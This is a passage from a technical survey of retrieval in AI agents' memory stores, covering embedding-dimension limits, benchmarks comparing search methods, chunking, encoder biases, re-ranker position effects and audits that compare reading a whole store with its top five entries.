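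The proof counts how many query vectors fit into the space. Two different sets need two different query vectors, and these must be at least 2γ apart, because two vectors closer than that give scores too similar to put different entries on top by the required gap. So one can draw a ball of radius γ around each query vector without any two overlapping. All the balls lie inside one larger ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so at most (1 + 1/γ)^d small balls fit. Each set of entries needs its own ball, which gives

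(number of sets of k entries from n) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

When the left side is larger, there is at least one set that no query returns with the required gap. Weller and colleagues treat γ = 0.1 as roughly standard in practice. At that value, a store of 1,000 entries needs at least 23 dimensions for k = 10 and 135 for k = 100. For a million entries and k = 1,000, the minimum is 3,296, which is more than many encoders produce.

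A minimum of this kind does not show how many dimensions are enough, so Weller and colleagues also tested the best case. They gave an optimizer the right answers and let it adjust the query and entry vectors directly, without any text or encoder. For k = 2, they raised the number of entries until the optimizer could no longer get every pair right. For 100 entries, it needed more than 18 dimensions, although the theorem's minimum is 4. A curve fitted to their results puts the limit at about 500,000 entries for 512 dimensions and 4 million for 1,024, though these are long extrapolations from small stores.

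Bangachev and colleagues reran this experiment with the sigmoid loss as the training objective and got a very different curve. A dimension close to 5 was enough, almost regardless of the number of entries, and the margins were larger than with the original objective. Much of the limit in the best-case experiment therefore seems to have come from the training objective, not the geometry. Weller and colleagues acknowledge a similar earlier result and note that people who train text encoders almost never use the sigmoid loss because it has performed worse for them. Bangachev and colleagues also show that k × log(n/k) dimensions, up to a constant factor, are both necessary and sufficient for the largest margin any embedding could achieve. Because this grows logarithmically with n, a store a thousand times larger needs only modestly more dimensions.

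The achievable margin is limited, however. According to Wang and colleagues, if every set of k entries in a large store must be retrievable, the score gap can't exceed about 1/√k, whatever the dimension. That is about 0.45 for k = 5 and 0.1 for k = 100. A gap of 0.2, which corresponds to γ = 0.1, is therefore impossible for all sets at once when k is much above 25. For an agent that retrieves five or ten entries, that gap is within the limit.

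### What the limits mean for a store of a few hundred entries

Most agents' memories are small by the standards of search engines. Yuan and colleagues divided conversations into three-turn pieces, which gave about 200 entries per conversation, and used k = 5 and 1,536 dimensions. For those values, the theorem of Weller and colleagues requires at least 10 dimensions. With 1,000 entries and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets, while the counting argument allows roughly 10¹⁶⁰⁰ query vectors in 1,536 dimensions, so the theorem does not rule out any set in either case.

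A different result gives a firmer answer for the smallest stores. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) describes a limit of d + 1 entries, based on Radon's theorem. In any larger store, some sets of entries cannot be separated from the rest. On the compass, where d is 2, this began with the fourth entry. Up to the limit, every set of every size has a query vector that returns it, provided that no embedding is a blend of the others. For an encoder with 1,536 dimensions, the limit is 1,537 entries, but the sets that become unreachable beyond it may contain hundreds of entries, more than any agent would request. In the paper's experiments, search quality on familiar kinds of question kept improving with larger embeddings, but at a falling rate, and on some unfamiliar tasks it got worse.

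So for a few hundred entries, and probably for several thousand, the dimension isn't the obstacle. Real encoders still fail on very small stores, as a test called LIMIT shows. Weller and colleagues built it from 50,000 short descriptions of people and the things they like, with 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?". Each question has exactly two right answers, both from the same group of 46 people, and the questions cover nearly every possible pair. The best embedding models ranked fewer than 20% of the right answers in their top 100 results.

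The researchers then kept only those 46 people in the store, making it smaller than most agents' memories. The table gives recall, the share of right answers found among the first 2, 10 and 20 results.

| Search method | First 2 | First 10 | First 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5-Mistral, an embedding model with 4,096 dimensions | 29.5% | 68.1% | 85.2% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, which keeps many vectors per text | 83.5% | 97.6% | 99.1% |
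| BM25 keyword scoring | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |

No single-vector model reached 60% recall with two results, even though the optimizer had fitted all the pairings among 46 entries into 12 dimensions. The encoders therefore had enough dimensions for this test but failed to use them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered every question correctly when given all 46 descriptions and all the questions in one prompt, which favours loading a small store whole where possible.

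Keyword search is not a general solution. When the researchers replaced the words for what people like with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while the Qwen3 embedding model's fell by about 39%. LIMIT also suits keyword search unusually well because each question repeats a phrase from the right descriptions, whereas the Dana rule and the host 7 request share no such phrase.

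*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) separates the two possible causes more directly. The researchers took the finished document embeddings from 20 search collections and checked, for each test question, whether any query vector would return the right documents. This means looking for a flat boundary with the right documents on one side, a standard optimization problem, and their method handles up to about 500,000 documents in two to four hours. On nearly all the collections, the best vectors achieved at least 95% recall, even when a small, old encoder had embedded the documents. The vectors that trained encoders produced from the questions rarely exceeded 50% recall and often stayed below 25%.

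More training didn't close the gap. On BRIGHT, a set of questions that take reasoning to match with their answers, fine-tuning raised two encoders' recall to 96% and 98% on the questions they trained on, but recall on new questions from the same categories was 15% and 25%. Wikum and colleagues caution that their training setup accounts for part of this and that better encoders may exist. They also examined only the sets of documents that the test questions ask for, so they haven't shown that every set is reachable. Still, their result is the most useful one for judging agents' memories. If it carries over, an entry that stays buried usually has a region of queries that would expose it, but the agent's natural wording falls outside that region.

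They also prove that such a failure can be hard to fix by training. In an artificial task they designed, a small neural network could turn every query into a perfect vector. But any learner that sees its training examples only through averages, as much of ordinary training does under certain conditions, would need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the vocabulary. The task is hard for such learners because changing one word in a query completely changes the right answers, so "waterproof insulated jacket" and "lightweight waterproof jacket" would have very different answers. The task is contrived, as they acknowledge, and a method that examines examples one at a time solves it quickly.

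Designers can relax the limits on single vectors by keeping several vectors per entry, as GTE-ModernColBERT does. For each vector in the query, the software finds the most similar vector in the entry, then adds up the similarity scores. Garg and Shiragur (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, construct collections for which single vectors would have to be exponentially long to rank the right documents first, while sets of vectors of moderate size are enough. On a benchmark based on this construction, leading single-vector models did poorly and barely improved with fine-tuning. Using several vectors per entry changes which entries surface, but the ranking is just as unreadable because a trained model still produces the vectors.

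### Which combinations fail

An overseer cannot tell from any of these results which entries to worry about. Weller and colleagues can prove that some combinations are unreachable, but they say they cannot predict which types of combination an encoder will fail on. Their theorem also covers only perfect retrieval of every set. They leave open what happens when a system may get some sets wrong, as is the case for every agent in use.

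*With Argus Eyes* (2026) offers a partial answer from experiment. It reports that a simple statistical separation of the embeddings can locate retrieval blind spots, the entities that off-the-shelf encoders tend to miss, and that small models trained on the embeddings can predict them. If the same held for agents' memories, an auditor could flag, before any task began, the entries at risk of not being retrieved. But these predictions would apply only to single entries, and would not cover pairs such as the Dana rule and the log note, or the effect of whatever the software saves next.

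## Experiments that change the retriever and keep the store

Given the formula action = F(c, R(M, q)), a researcher can replace the ranking procedure R, keep the memory store M, the question and the language model F the same, and check whether the agent's answers change. Several groups ran such experiments on agents' memories in 2025 and 2026. Researchers who study document search (finding passages in articles or web pages) have tested the individual components more closely.

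### Nine versions of one memory system

Yuan and colleagues combined their three ways of storing a conversation (raw three-turn pieces, extracted facts, and session summaries) with three search methods: cosine similarity, BM25, and hybrid retrieval re-ranked by GPT-5.2. They tested all nine combinations on the same 1,540 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten long conversations. The questions ask for single facts, dates, or facts scattered across several sessions. GPT-5-mini always wrote the answer from five retrieved entries. A language model then compared the answer with the correct one and judged whether each retrieved entry could have helped.

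In the table, a retrieval failure is a wrong answer for which the retrieved entries held too little information. The relevant entries column shows the reported precision multiplied by five.

| Stored as | Search | Correct answers | Relevant entries among the five | Retrieval failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pieces | BM25 | 59.2% | 0.7 | 35.3% |
| Raw pieces | Cosine | 77.9% | 1.3 | 15.8% |
| Raw pieces | Hybrid | 81.1% | 1.5 | 11.4% |
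| Extracted facts | BM25 | 49.4% | 0.5 | 46.3% |
| Extracted facts | Cosine | 72.2% | 1.1 | 21.2% |
| Extracted facts | Hybrid | 77.3% | 1.4 | 15.1% |
| Session summaries | BM25 | 62.7% | 0.9 | 29.8% |
| Session summaries | Cosine | 70.1% | 1.1 | 20.4% |
| Session summaries | Hybrid | 73.3% | 1.1 | 18.2% |

Averaged over the three kinds of store, accuracy was 57.1% with BM25, 73.4% with cosine similarity and 77.2% with hybrid retrieval, a range of 20 points. Yuan and colleagues put the effect of the storage method at 3 to 8 points. That fits the averages, where the storage methods differ by 6.4 points, but not the BM25 results, where summaries beat extracted facts by 13.3 points. Changing the search method shifted accuracy by 10.6 points for summaries and 27.9 points for extracted facts. On average, the choice of search mattered more than the choice of storage, but the headline numbers overstate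 the difference. Raw pieces scored highest under cosine and hybrid retrieval, while summaries scored highest under BM25. Yuan and colleagues think this is because summaries contain more words for a keyword search to match.

Precision at 5, the share of the five retrieved entries that the judge considered relevant, ranged from 10.6% to 29.4%. The model therefore received an average of about 0.5 to 1.5 relevant entries per question. BM25 on extracted facts averaged 0.53, so it retrieved no relevant entry for at least 47% of questions.

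These percentages are better than they look, because each question has few relevant turns. *LMEB*, a benchmark for memory search (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), counts about 1.4 per LoCoMo question. If each relevant turn sat in its own entry, a perfect search that had to return five entries would reach a precision of only 28%. The best version already reaches that, probably because the judge also accepted some entries that LoCoMo's labels leave out. Precision is more useful here for comparing versions, and across the nine it rose almost in step with accuracy (a correlation of 0.98).

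A "retrieval failure" can mean that the search missed an answer in the store or that the store lacked the detail, for instance because the model that extracted the facts had dropped it. Yuan and colleagues did not measure the two separately. The raw pieces mostly avoid this ambiguity because the software saved every turn word for word. With the same store of raw pieces, retrieval failed on 35.3% of questions using BM25 and 11.4% using hybrid retrieval.

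The judge somewhat overstated the share of retrieval failures. Human annotators checked 200 wrong answers and attributed 39 of them to the model misusing relevant entries it had received. The judge had classified 16 of those 39 as retrieval failures. Humans and the judge agreed on whether an answer was correct in 92% of 200 cases. The study used one answering model, one benchmark and a fixed k of 5, so its percentages may not carry over to other systems.

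### From changed answers to changed entries

On the raw pieces, the hybrid version's accuracy was 21.9 percentage points higher than the BM25 version's. The store, the questions and the answering model were the same, so the difference must come from which entries were surfaced or their order, apart from chance variation in the model's output and errors by the judge. Setting those aside, the two versions must have surfaced different entries, or the same entries in a different order, for at least 337 of the 1,540 questions. The number is probably much higher, because different entries can lead to the same answer.

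*Beyond Benchmarks* (2024) directly compares the text that different encoders retrieve in document search. The researchers ran several encoders over the same chunks and measured the overlap between their top-10 lists with the Jaccard similarity, the number of chunks on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two such lists that share four chunks score 4/16, or 0.25. Over 25 queries on each of two small collections, the lists overlapped little, even for encoders that arranged the texts in similar ways overall. The overlap was smallest when the encoders retrieved few chunks, as is typical for agents' memories.

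A reader of the store might have seen that the raw pieces contained the answers and predicted that the agent would answer every question correctly. In these experiments, that prediction would have been right for 81% of questions with hybrid retrieval and 59% with BM25.

However, LoCoMo tests question answering, not goals. Its questions name the information needed, which makes the search easier. An agent paying a new printing company doesn't ask whom it has to consult first, so its query has less in common with the rule about Priya than a direct question would. The benchmark may therefore understate how often the search fails to retrieve a rule. But a missing rule may also matter less than a missing fact. No model can guess the date on which Lena adopted her dog, but a well-trained model may ask before a risky payment without any stored rule. Retrieved entries also don't always change the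 output. In 6.6% to 29.2% of questions, depending on the version, GPT-5-mini gave the same answer with the entries as without them. Yuan and colleagues measured how often the search changes a factual answer, but not how often it changes a decision that depends on a stored rule.

### Other experiments on agents' memories

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, separated the two causes that Yuan and colleagues combine. They wrote 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each and used random codes as answers, so that models could not know them from training. With the whole history in the prompt, two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, answered 71% and 91% of the questions correctly. When the software instead retrieved the eight closest chunks by cosine similarity, they scored 53.5% and 56.5%, and those chunks included the necessary evidence only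 about 60% of the time. Goyal and Ray then gave the models the correct chunk, followed by the original event, to measure how much accuracy each step recovered, and found that the search accounted for 81% of the shortfall.

The result reversed for notes that a model had written from the history, where the writing step accounted for 80% of the shortfall and the search for 6%. This is partly due to the experiment's design. The models received about 111 KiB of notes from a store limited to 128 KiB, so the search could exclude little.

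Changing the retriever doesn't always change the result. In *MEMTIER* (2026), the software selects whole sessions, then searches inside them. On 100 questions, BM25, embeddings and a hybrid of the two selected the same sessions, and embeddings helped only with the search inside them. But the selection was poor. For questions whose answer spans several sessions, the answer was missing from the top two entries 96% of the time. When the researchers supplied the correct sessions, accuracy rose from 35% to 55%. Agreement between retrievers is therefore weak evidence that the right entries were retrieved.

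*RippleMem* (2026) switched off one part of the search at a time on LoCoMo and kept the stored memories and the models fixed. The complete system scored 87.1%. It scored 83.1% without the step that follows links from the first hits to related entries, and 83.8% without cues such as shared people, places and dates. These differences are much smaller than the gap between BM25 and hybrid retrieval, presumably because the rest of the search still found most of the evidence.

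The cutoff k can matter more than any of these parts. In *Memanto* (2026), a paper by the builders of a memory system, raising k above 10 increased accuracy from 56.6% to 77.0% on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about past chat sessions, and by 6.6 points on LoCoMo. After another small change to the system, raising k to 100 added 5.8 points on LongMemEval and 3.4 on LoCoMo. A larger k brings the retrieved set R(M, q) closer to the full store M, but makes the prompt longer.

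### Chunk size and boundaries

In *Rethinking Chunk Size For Long-Document Retrieval*, Bhat, Rudat and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of chunk size alone on document search. They cut long documents into chunks of 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens without overlap, embedded them with two encoders (Stella and Snowflake), and ranked them by cosine similarity. Each answer appeared only once in its document. The table gives the share of questions whose top-ranked chunk contained the answer, for three of the six collections.

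| Collection | Encoder | 64-token chunks | 1,024-token chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, short factual answers | Stella | 64.2% | 38.6% |
| SQuAD, short factual answers | Snowflake | 60.9% | 42.9% |
| TechQA, long technical answers | Stella | 4.9% | 61.9% |
| TechQA, long technical answers | Snowflake | 4.5% | 71.5% |
| COVID-QA, biomedical papers | Stella | 52.1% | 30.8% |
| COVID-QA, biomedical papers | Snowflake | 39.0% | 54.2% |

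Large chunks did better on TechQA partly because they hold more text. A 1,024-token chunk is sixteen times as long as a 64-token one, so it is more likely to contain an answer, and an answer of about 47 tokens often doesn't fit whole into a small chunk. Large chunks still did worse on SQuAD, where long passages seem to dilute the one sentence that matters. On COVID-QA, the same change of size hurt one encoder and helped the other, so the best size depends on the encoder as well as the text. Bhat and colleagues describe Stella as the encoder that suits large chunks, but in their results Snowflake did better at 1,024 tokens on five of the six collections.

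There is less evidence from agents' memories. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025) reports an experiment in which the software always retrieved ten chunks and only their size changed. Smaller chunks could improve accuracy on questions about a particular fact, but changing the size hurt performance on tasks that require understanding the whole history. Because ten small chunks contain less text than ten large ones, the experiment changed both how the text was cut and how much of the store the model saw.

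Studies of document search disagree about whether the placement of chunk boundaries matters, apart from chunk length. On a clinical decision task, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025) rated 87% of answers as at least somewhat accurate when the software adapted the boundaries to the text, against 50% with fixed lengths, according to *Semantic Entanglement in Vector-Based Retrieval* (2026). Qu and colleagues (2025) found that fixed chunks of 200 words matched or beat chunks divided by meaning, according to *Knowledge Compression via Question Generation* (2025). *MoC* (2025) kept the average chunk length equal across methods and found that boundaries placed by meaning separated the text only slightly more clearly than fixed ones. Some of the advantage that other studies report for boundaries fitted to the text may therefore come from differences in chunk length.

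### Short, early and literally matching text

Two entries can contain the same information and still get different scores because of how someone phrased them. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, measured this with pairs of short documents built from Wikipedia text. For each of 250 questions, the two documents in a pair differed in one respect only. Encoders gave higher scores to

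- the answer sentence alone than to the same sentence followed by the rest of the article;
- a document that opened with the answer sentence than to one that placed it later;
- a name spelled as in the question than to a variant of it, such as "United States" for "US";
- a document that repeated the name than to one that mentioned it once.

The researchers then combined several of these effects in pairs of documents. One document in each pair named the subject of the question twice and added a sentence about it that did not contain the answer. The other contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and four after. Six encoders gave the document with the answer the higher score in only 0.4% to 2.4% of the pairs. ColBERT, which keeps several vectors per text, did so in 7.6%, and ReasonIR-8B, a larger encoder, in 8.0%.

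Fayyaz and colleagues designed this last test to be hard, so it shows how strong the effects are in combination but gives little indication of how often an ordinary search fails. Most of the encoders are also several years old. The study didn't test searches of an agent's memory, but entries in such memories do vary in length, wording and where the relevant information appears. If the effects carry over, a one-line rule such as "Ask Priya before paying a supplier for the first time" is more likely to be retrieved on its own than in the middle of a session summary. Position should matter little where each entry is one turn of a conversation, since LoCoMo's turns average 39 words. It could matter more in LongMemEval, where the entries are whole sessions of about 240 words.

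The preference for early text can also make an encoder look better than it is. In BrowseComp-Plus, a document-search benchmark for research agents, the first 512 tokens of the documents preserved the answer for 86.5% of questions, according to *SAGE* (2026). An encoder that mostly represents the start of a document does well on that benchmark. In SAGE's own collection, the documents are about twice as long and the evidence is spread through them, and BM25 consistently beat the embedding models.

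Encoders also tend to favor text that names a likely answer. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested eight encoders, including Contriever, E5 and Qwen3-Embedding, on passages that differed only in the answer they named. The encoders gave higher scores to passages with the answer that the model itself predicted as more likely, even when the passage stated a different relation from the one in the question. The passages contained general facts, not an agent's notes. But many useful entries in a memory store record exceptions that a model would not guess, and this bias would rank them lower.

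### Re-rankers and the order of candidates

MemFit's cross-encoder scores each candidate separately, so their order cannot affect the scores. When a language model re-ranks a whole list, the order in which it receives the candidates can affect the result.

Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, gave LLM re-rankers the same candidates in two orders, once as the first search had ranked them and once shuffled. They measured the results with nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when the relevant passages are nearer the top of the first ten. Shuffling lowered the average score across ten document collections from 51.1 to 49.8 for the re-ranker RankZephyr and from 51.6 to 49.8 for another called First. In a second test, they moved the relevant passage through all 20 input positions, and existing re-rankers did worse when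 it came late.

Qiao and colleagues trace the effect partly to how language models distribute attention and partly to training data in which the relevant passages mostly came first. Software can add to it, because when a re-ranker leaves candidates out of its output, the software often appends them at the end in their original order. After the researchers retrained a re-ranker with the relevant passages spread evenly across positions, shuffling lowered its score by only 0.4 points.

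The drop can be larger than one or two points. In *ResRank* (2026), reversing the candidates lowered the re-ranker's score by more than six points on average across a set of document-search benchmarks. According to the paper, a reversed list is unusual in practice because the first search normally puts relevant passages near the top. Hybrid retrieval weakens this protection somewhat, because a pool that combines a cosine list and a keyword list has no single natural order, so the software has to impose one.

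Average scores can also hide changes in which items rank highest. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) found that reordering the same candidates in recommender systems changed their scores, the preferences between pairs of items and the final rankings. The size of these changes did not always track the quality of the recommendations. For an agent that retrieves five memories, an unstable preference between the fifth and sixth candidates decides whether the model sees a memory, even if the average quality of the list stays the same.

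Re-ranking can still be useful. Zhao and colleagues tested 13 re-rankers, each added to the same first search over memory data, and every one raised the average score, from 54.8 to between 59.1 and 68.7. On conversations, the largest Qwen re-ranker raised the score from 50.8 to 66.4.

### A new encoder over old text

An operator can also replace the encoder without changing the stored text. In their experiment with artificial histories, Goyal and Ray replaced version 1.0 of bge-large-en with version 1.5 over the same chunks and averaged the results over the two answering models.

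| Embeddings in the store | Recall among the eight surfaced chunks | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| All from the old encoder | 48.5% | 42.6% |
| Half old, half new | 52.1% | 47.5% |
| All from the new encoder | 60.0% | 54.5% |

The complete upgrade gained 12 points, while the half-finished one gained only 5. Embeddings from the two versions are not comparable, but both consist of 1,024 numbers, so the software reports no error when a store mixes them. Goyal and Ray had set their test of the mixed store, with a five-point threshold, before they collected the main results, and the seven-point loss against a complete upgrade exceeded that threshold. Re-embedding a history cost about $0.013, so the difficulty is noticing that it needs to be done.

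The experiment covers one upgrade of one encoder, in a system without keyword search or re-ranking. The new version is also weak by current standards, ranking 26th of the 30 encoders that Zhao and colleagues tested on memory data. A stronger system might lose less. But any replacement encoder gives every entry a new embedding, and comparing the stored text before and after won't reveal the change.

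Studies of document search show how much worse retrieval can get when old and new embeddings are mixed. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) simulated a large upgrade on a million news texts, from a simple method that averages word vectors to a modern encoder. Searching the old embeddings with queries from the new encoder gave 21% of the recall of a complete rebuild. A small model trained to translate between the two sets of embeddings raised this to 71.5%. In a milder upgrade, recall with such a model was 99.2% of a complete rebuild's.

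Approximate search can lose accuracy when the encoder changes, because the software tunes its shortcuts to the embeddings it has already seen. *IVF-TQ* (2026) describes a test on web passages in which the researchers tuned an index on 200,000 embeddings from one encoder and then added hundreds of thousands from another. With a standard method and no retuning, recall among the first ten results was 72% after a mild change of encoder and 52% after a harsh one. Most agents' stores are small enough for exact search, which avoids this problem.

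### Choosing an encoder from a leaderboard

Developers often choose an encoder by its score on a general benchmark, most commonly MTEB, which includes many document-search tests. Zhao and colleagues checked whether that score predicts how well the encoder searches memories. They used LMEB, which has 22 English datasets in four groups: past events, conversations, general knowledge, and know-how such as tools and past solutions. They ran 30 encoders on it and compared the results with the same encoders' scores on MTEB's search tests.

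The correlation between MTEB scores and memory scores was 0.27, so MTEB scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in memory scores. By group, the correlation was 0.06 for events, 0.09 for conversations, 0.19 for general knowledge and 0.54 for know-how, and only the know-how correlation was statistically significant. Larger encoders did not reliably score higher either. Stella, with 435 million parameters, scored 57.9, while an eight-billion-parameter Qwen encoder scored 55.9. Of the 30 encoders, 24 scored lowest on conversations.

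With only 30 encoders, an overall correlation of 0.27 is compatible with anything from about −0.1 to 0.6. MTEB scores also poorly predicted results for the general-knowledge group, which consists of passages from scientific papers, reports and novels, much like ordinary document search. That is hard to explain if the correlation is weak because memories are a special kind of text. Some of the weakness may therefore reflect the choice of encoders or noise in the scores. Even so, a high place on the general leaderboard gives a developer little assurance that an encoder will find the right turn in a conversation.

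Zhao and colleagues also kept the encoder and the stored text fixed and added a sentence describing the task before each query, as the makers of many encoders recommend. This raised the scores of two encoders, lowered those of three, including bge-large-en version 1.5, and left one almost unchanged.

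## Experiments that compare reading the whole store with querying it

Yuan and colleagues did not distinguish between facts absent from the store and facts that the search missed. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did, in *MEMAUDIT*. They let agents build up memories of their users, then had a language model reconstruct what the agents had learned, once from the whole memory store, M, and once from the five entries that the agent's own search returned, R(M, q).

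### Hidden traits and ordinary requests

A language model played 50 invented users, working from a detailed biography of each. Each user had 31 hidden traits: seven skills, seven areas of knowledge, seven past events with lasting consequences, five views of themselves, and five preferences about how an assistant should help. For example, one user wanted firm correction when something was wrong. The agents never saw the list of traits, which the researchers used as 1,550 known answers to check against.

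Each trait had its own task, a request for everyday help that gave the user an opening to reveal the trait. Another model read only the request and guessed what it implied about the sender. If the wording gave a trait away, the software had the request rewritten. The agent then worked through a user's 31 tasks and kept its memory from one to the next. The researchers changed only the memory system:

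- no memory;
- raw turns, saved word for word and searched by cosine similarity;
- A-Mem, in which a language model writes notes, links them and revises them;
- Mem0, in which a language model extracts facts and merges them;
- Mem-T, in which a specially trained model decides what to store and runs several searches over separate collections.

The agents completed at least 99.8% of the tasks in every setting, even without memory, so their success did not show what they had retained.

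After the last task, a language model described each trait in at most 15 words or answered "unknown". For the full-store reading, it received every entry. For the top-5 reading, it received only what the memory system returned for a fixed query, such as "What best describes the user's geographic_knowledge?", followed by a general description of that kind of trait. The model then graded each description against the hidden one on a five-step scale from 0 to 1. The researchers averaged the grades within each of the five trait groups, then averaged the five results.

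### How much five entries leave out

In the table, a trait counts as recovered if its description scored at least 0.75. The last two columns leave out traits that, according to the model, the user never revealed.

| Memory system | Entries per user | Score, whole store | Score, top 5 | Revealed traits recovered, whole store | Revealed traits recovered, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw turns | 155 | 0.624 | 0.503 | 67.1% | 50.6% |
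| Mem0 | 204 | 0.613 | 0.473 | 66.0% | 47.8% |
| A-Mem | 109 | 0.611 | 0.540 | 65.5% | 57.1% |
| Mem-T | 471 | 0.130 | 0.465 | 13.9% | 46.9% |

Mem-T's whole-store figures are not comparable with the others, because most of its stores did not fit into the reading model's prompt. For the other three systems, the score fell by 0.07 to 0.14 when the reading model received the top five entries instead of all of them, and the recovery rate fell by about 8 to 18 points. Only a few users had a slightly better score with the top five.

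The recovery rates understate the loss because the model checked whether a user had revealed a trait only when the reader had missed it. Some traits that the reader had worked out from the whole store, perhaps from hints in several conversations, were therefore excluded as "not revealed" when the reader missed them in the top five. Counting recovered traits out of all 1,550 avoids this problem. By that count, the reader recovered roughly a fifth to a third fewer traits from the top five than from the whole store. The number fell from 950 to 769 for A-Mem, from 982 to 682 for raw turns and from 961 to 628 for Mem0.

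Reading the full store is an imperfect measure too. The raw-turns system saves everything anyone says, yet the reader missed 481 traits that the user had apparently revealed. Either the reader failed to infer those traits from the saved text, or the model was wrong about what the user had revealed.

The ranking of the systems also changed. On the whole store, the three comparable systems scored within 0.013 of each other, with raw turns first and A-Mem last, so an auditor who read only whole stores would have had little reason to prefer one. On the top five entries, A-Mem led raw turns by 0.037 and Mem0 by 0.067. In a follow-up test, Ma and colleagues gave an answering model only the top five entries and measured how well its answers fitted each user. The order matched the top-five ranking, though the differences were small. A-Mem scored 3.77 out of 5, raw turns 3.73 and Mem0 3.72, compared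 with 3.39 without memory.

One-off events suffered more from the cut than stated preferences did:

| Memory system | Past events, whole store | Past events, top 5 | Preferences, whole store | Preferences, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw turns | 0.451 | 0.297 | 0.759 | 0.736 |
| Mem0 | 0.423 | 0.242 | 0.765 | 0.736 |
| A-Mem | 0.416 | 0.351 | 0.773 | 0.721 |

Events lost between 16% and 43% of their score, and preferences lost between 3% and 7%. Users mention how they like their answers in many conversations, so a search has many chances to find evidence of a preference, whereas an event may come up only once. Rarity is probably not the whole explanation, because areas of knowledge lost about as many points as events when the reader saw only five entries. Events had also scored much lower on the whole store, which Ma and colleagues attribute to entries that record what happened without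 its consequence. For example, one pupil had learned that asking questions helps more than pretending to understand, but the descriptions drawn from the stores were mostly about techniques for getting through a worksheet.

### One trait, from the conversation to the score

The appendix describes a man who knew the roads in his region in the practical way a delivery driver does. His task was to ask for help choosing the order of a couple of stops, so that he would drive less and not get stuck on the wrong side of town. The request named no places, but the store held concrete details from the agent's conversations with him, such as addresses and the choice between west-side and downtown routes.

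A model that read the whole A-Mem store wrote that he "knows basic Batavia routing and local stop sequencing", which scored 0.75. The descriptions from the raw turns and from Mem0 also named the area and scored 0.75.

The software then searched each store with the question about his "geographic_knowledge". In A-Mem, the three highest-ranked entries were his approval of a short message to a customer, his approval of some plain wording, and a request about customers who were anxious about a delay. None concerned roads. The reader answered "unknown" and scored 0, as it did with the raw turns and Mem0. The encoder placed the question too far from the entries about routes because the question was abstract and the entries were concrete.

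Querying Mem-T revealed the trait. One of its top entries recorded that the user wanted to avoid the wrong side of town and included the inference that he needed help with routes and traffic. The resulting description scored 0.75. Reading the whole store had scored 0 on the same trait because the store was too large.

If he later asked for the best way to an address on the west side, his question would share words with the stored entries about routes, so an ordinary search would probably find them.

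### How far the scores can be trusted

The fixed queries are the biggest limit on what the comparison shows. Ma and colleagues deliberately kept the user's circumstances out of them, whereas an agent would usually search with words from its current task. The researchers also tested only one cutoff, the top five results (k = 5). In *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?*, A-Mem's results contained the needed evidence for 69.5% of questions at k = 5 and 85.9% at k = 10. SimpleMem, another system, did best when only the first result counted.

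The users were all Americans invented by a model, which picked traits on which each person had a clear stance. Real people may reveal less or change their minds, so Ma and colleagues treat the absolute scores as upper bounds.

One model, GPT-5.4 mini, wrote the descriptions, graded them and decided what users had revealed. Four other models regraded the same descriptions. The two Claude models gave scores up to 0.07 lower, but every model ranked raw turns first on the whole store and A-Mem first on the top five, and the gap between the two readings stayed about the same or grew. The grades can still depend on wording. For the user who wanted firm correction, the phrase "high pushback tolerance" scored 0 and "low pushback tolerance" scored 0.75, although both descriptions rested on similar behaviour.

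People reviewed a small sample of 120 labels that explain why a trait was missed and agreed with 90. They confirmed that the user had revealed the trait in 22 of 30 cases that the model had attributed to memory. This check did not cover the grades themselves.

The traits also belong to users, and Ma and colleagues did not test whether a reader can recover an agent's own goals or plans. An auditor searching a store for those would probably need an equally abstract query, such as what the agent is trying to achieve. The delivery-route case suggests that such a query can miss plain evidence, so reading every entry is the safer way to detect a dangerous plan when the store is small enough.

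### Stores too large to read in one go

Mem-T's store was too large for the reading model to accept in full for most users. It averaged 471 entries per user, each about 1,000 characters long, or some 470,000 characters before labels and links. The reader answered "unknown" for many traits, and the score fell to 0.130. The top-5 score of 0.465 shows that the store contained usable evidence. An auditor could read such a store in parts, but would then have to connect clues across them. Ma and colleagues deliberately put each store into a single prompt to expose stores that are hard to audit.

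A model can also fail to answer questions about a text that fits in its prompt. In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model up to 100,000 tokens of raw conversation. It answered 22.2% of the questions correctly on LongMemEval-S, a version of the benchmark with long chat histories. When a search picked ten turns for it to read, the same model answered 78.0% correctly.

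Stronger models read long histories much better. He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Tax*, ran a similar comparison on the same benchmark with three newer models:

| Answering model | Whole history | Two rounds of search | Only the relevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 58.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68.4% | 81.4% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.0% | 90.0% | 92.8% |

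On MINT-Eval, a benchmark with harder questions that combine several pieces of evidence, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 39.7% with the whole history and 34.5% with two rounds of search. These models were answering questions, which is easier than looking for something nobody has described in advance. Still, the results suggest that the quality of a full-store reading depends on the reader, and that a weak model's failure to find something in a large store is poor evidence that it isn't there.

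### Stored, but absent when a task needs it

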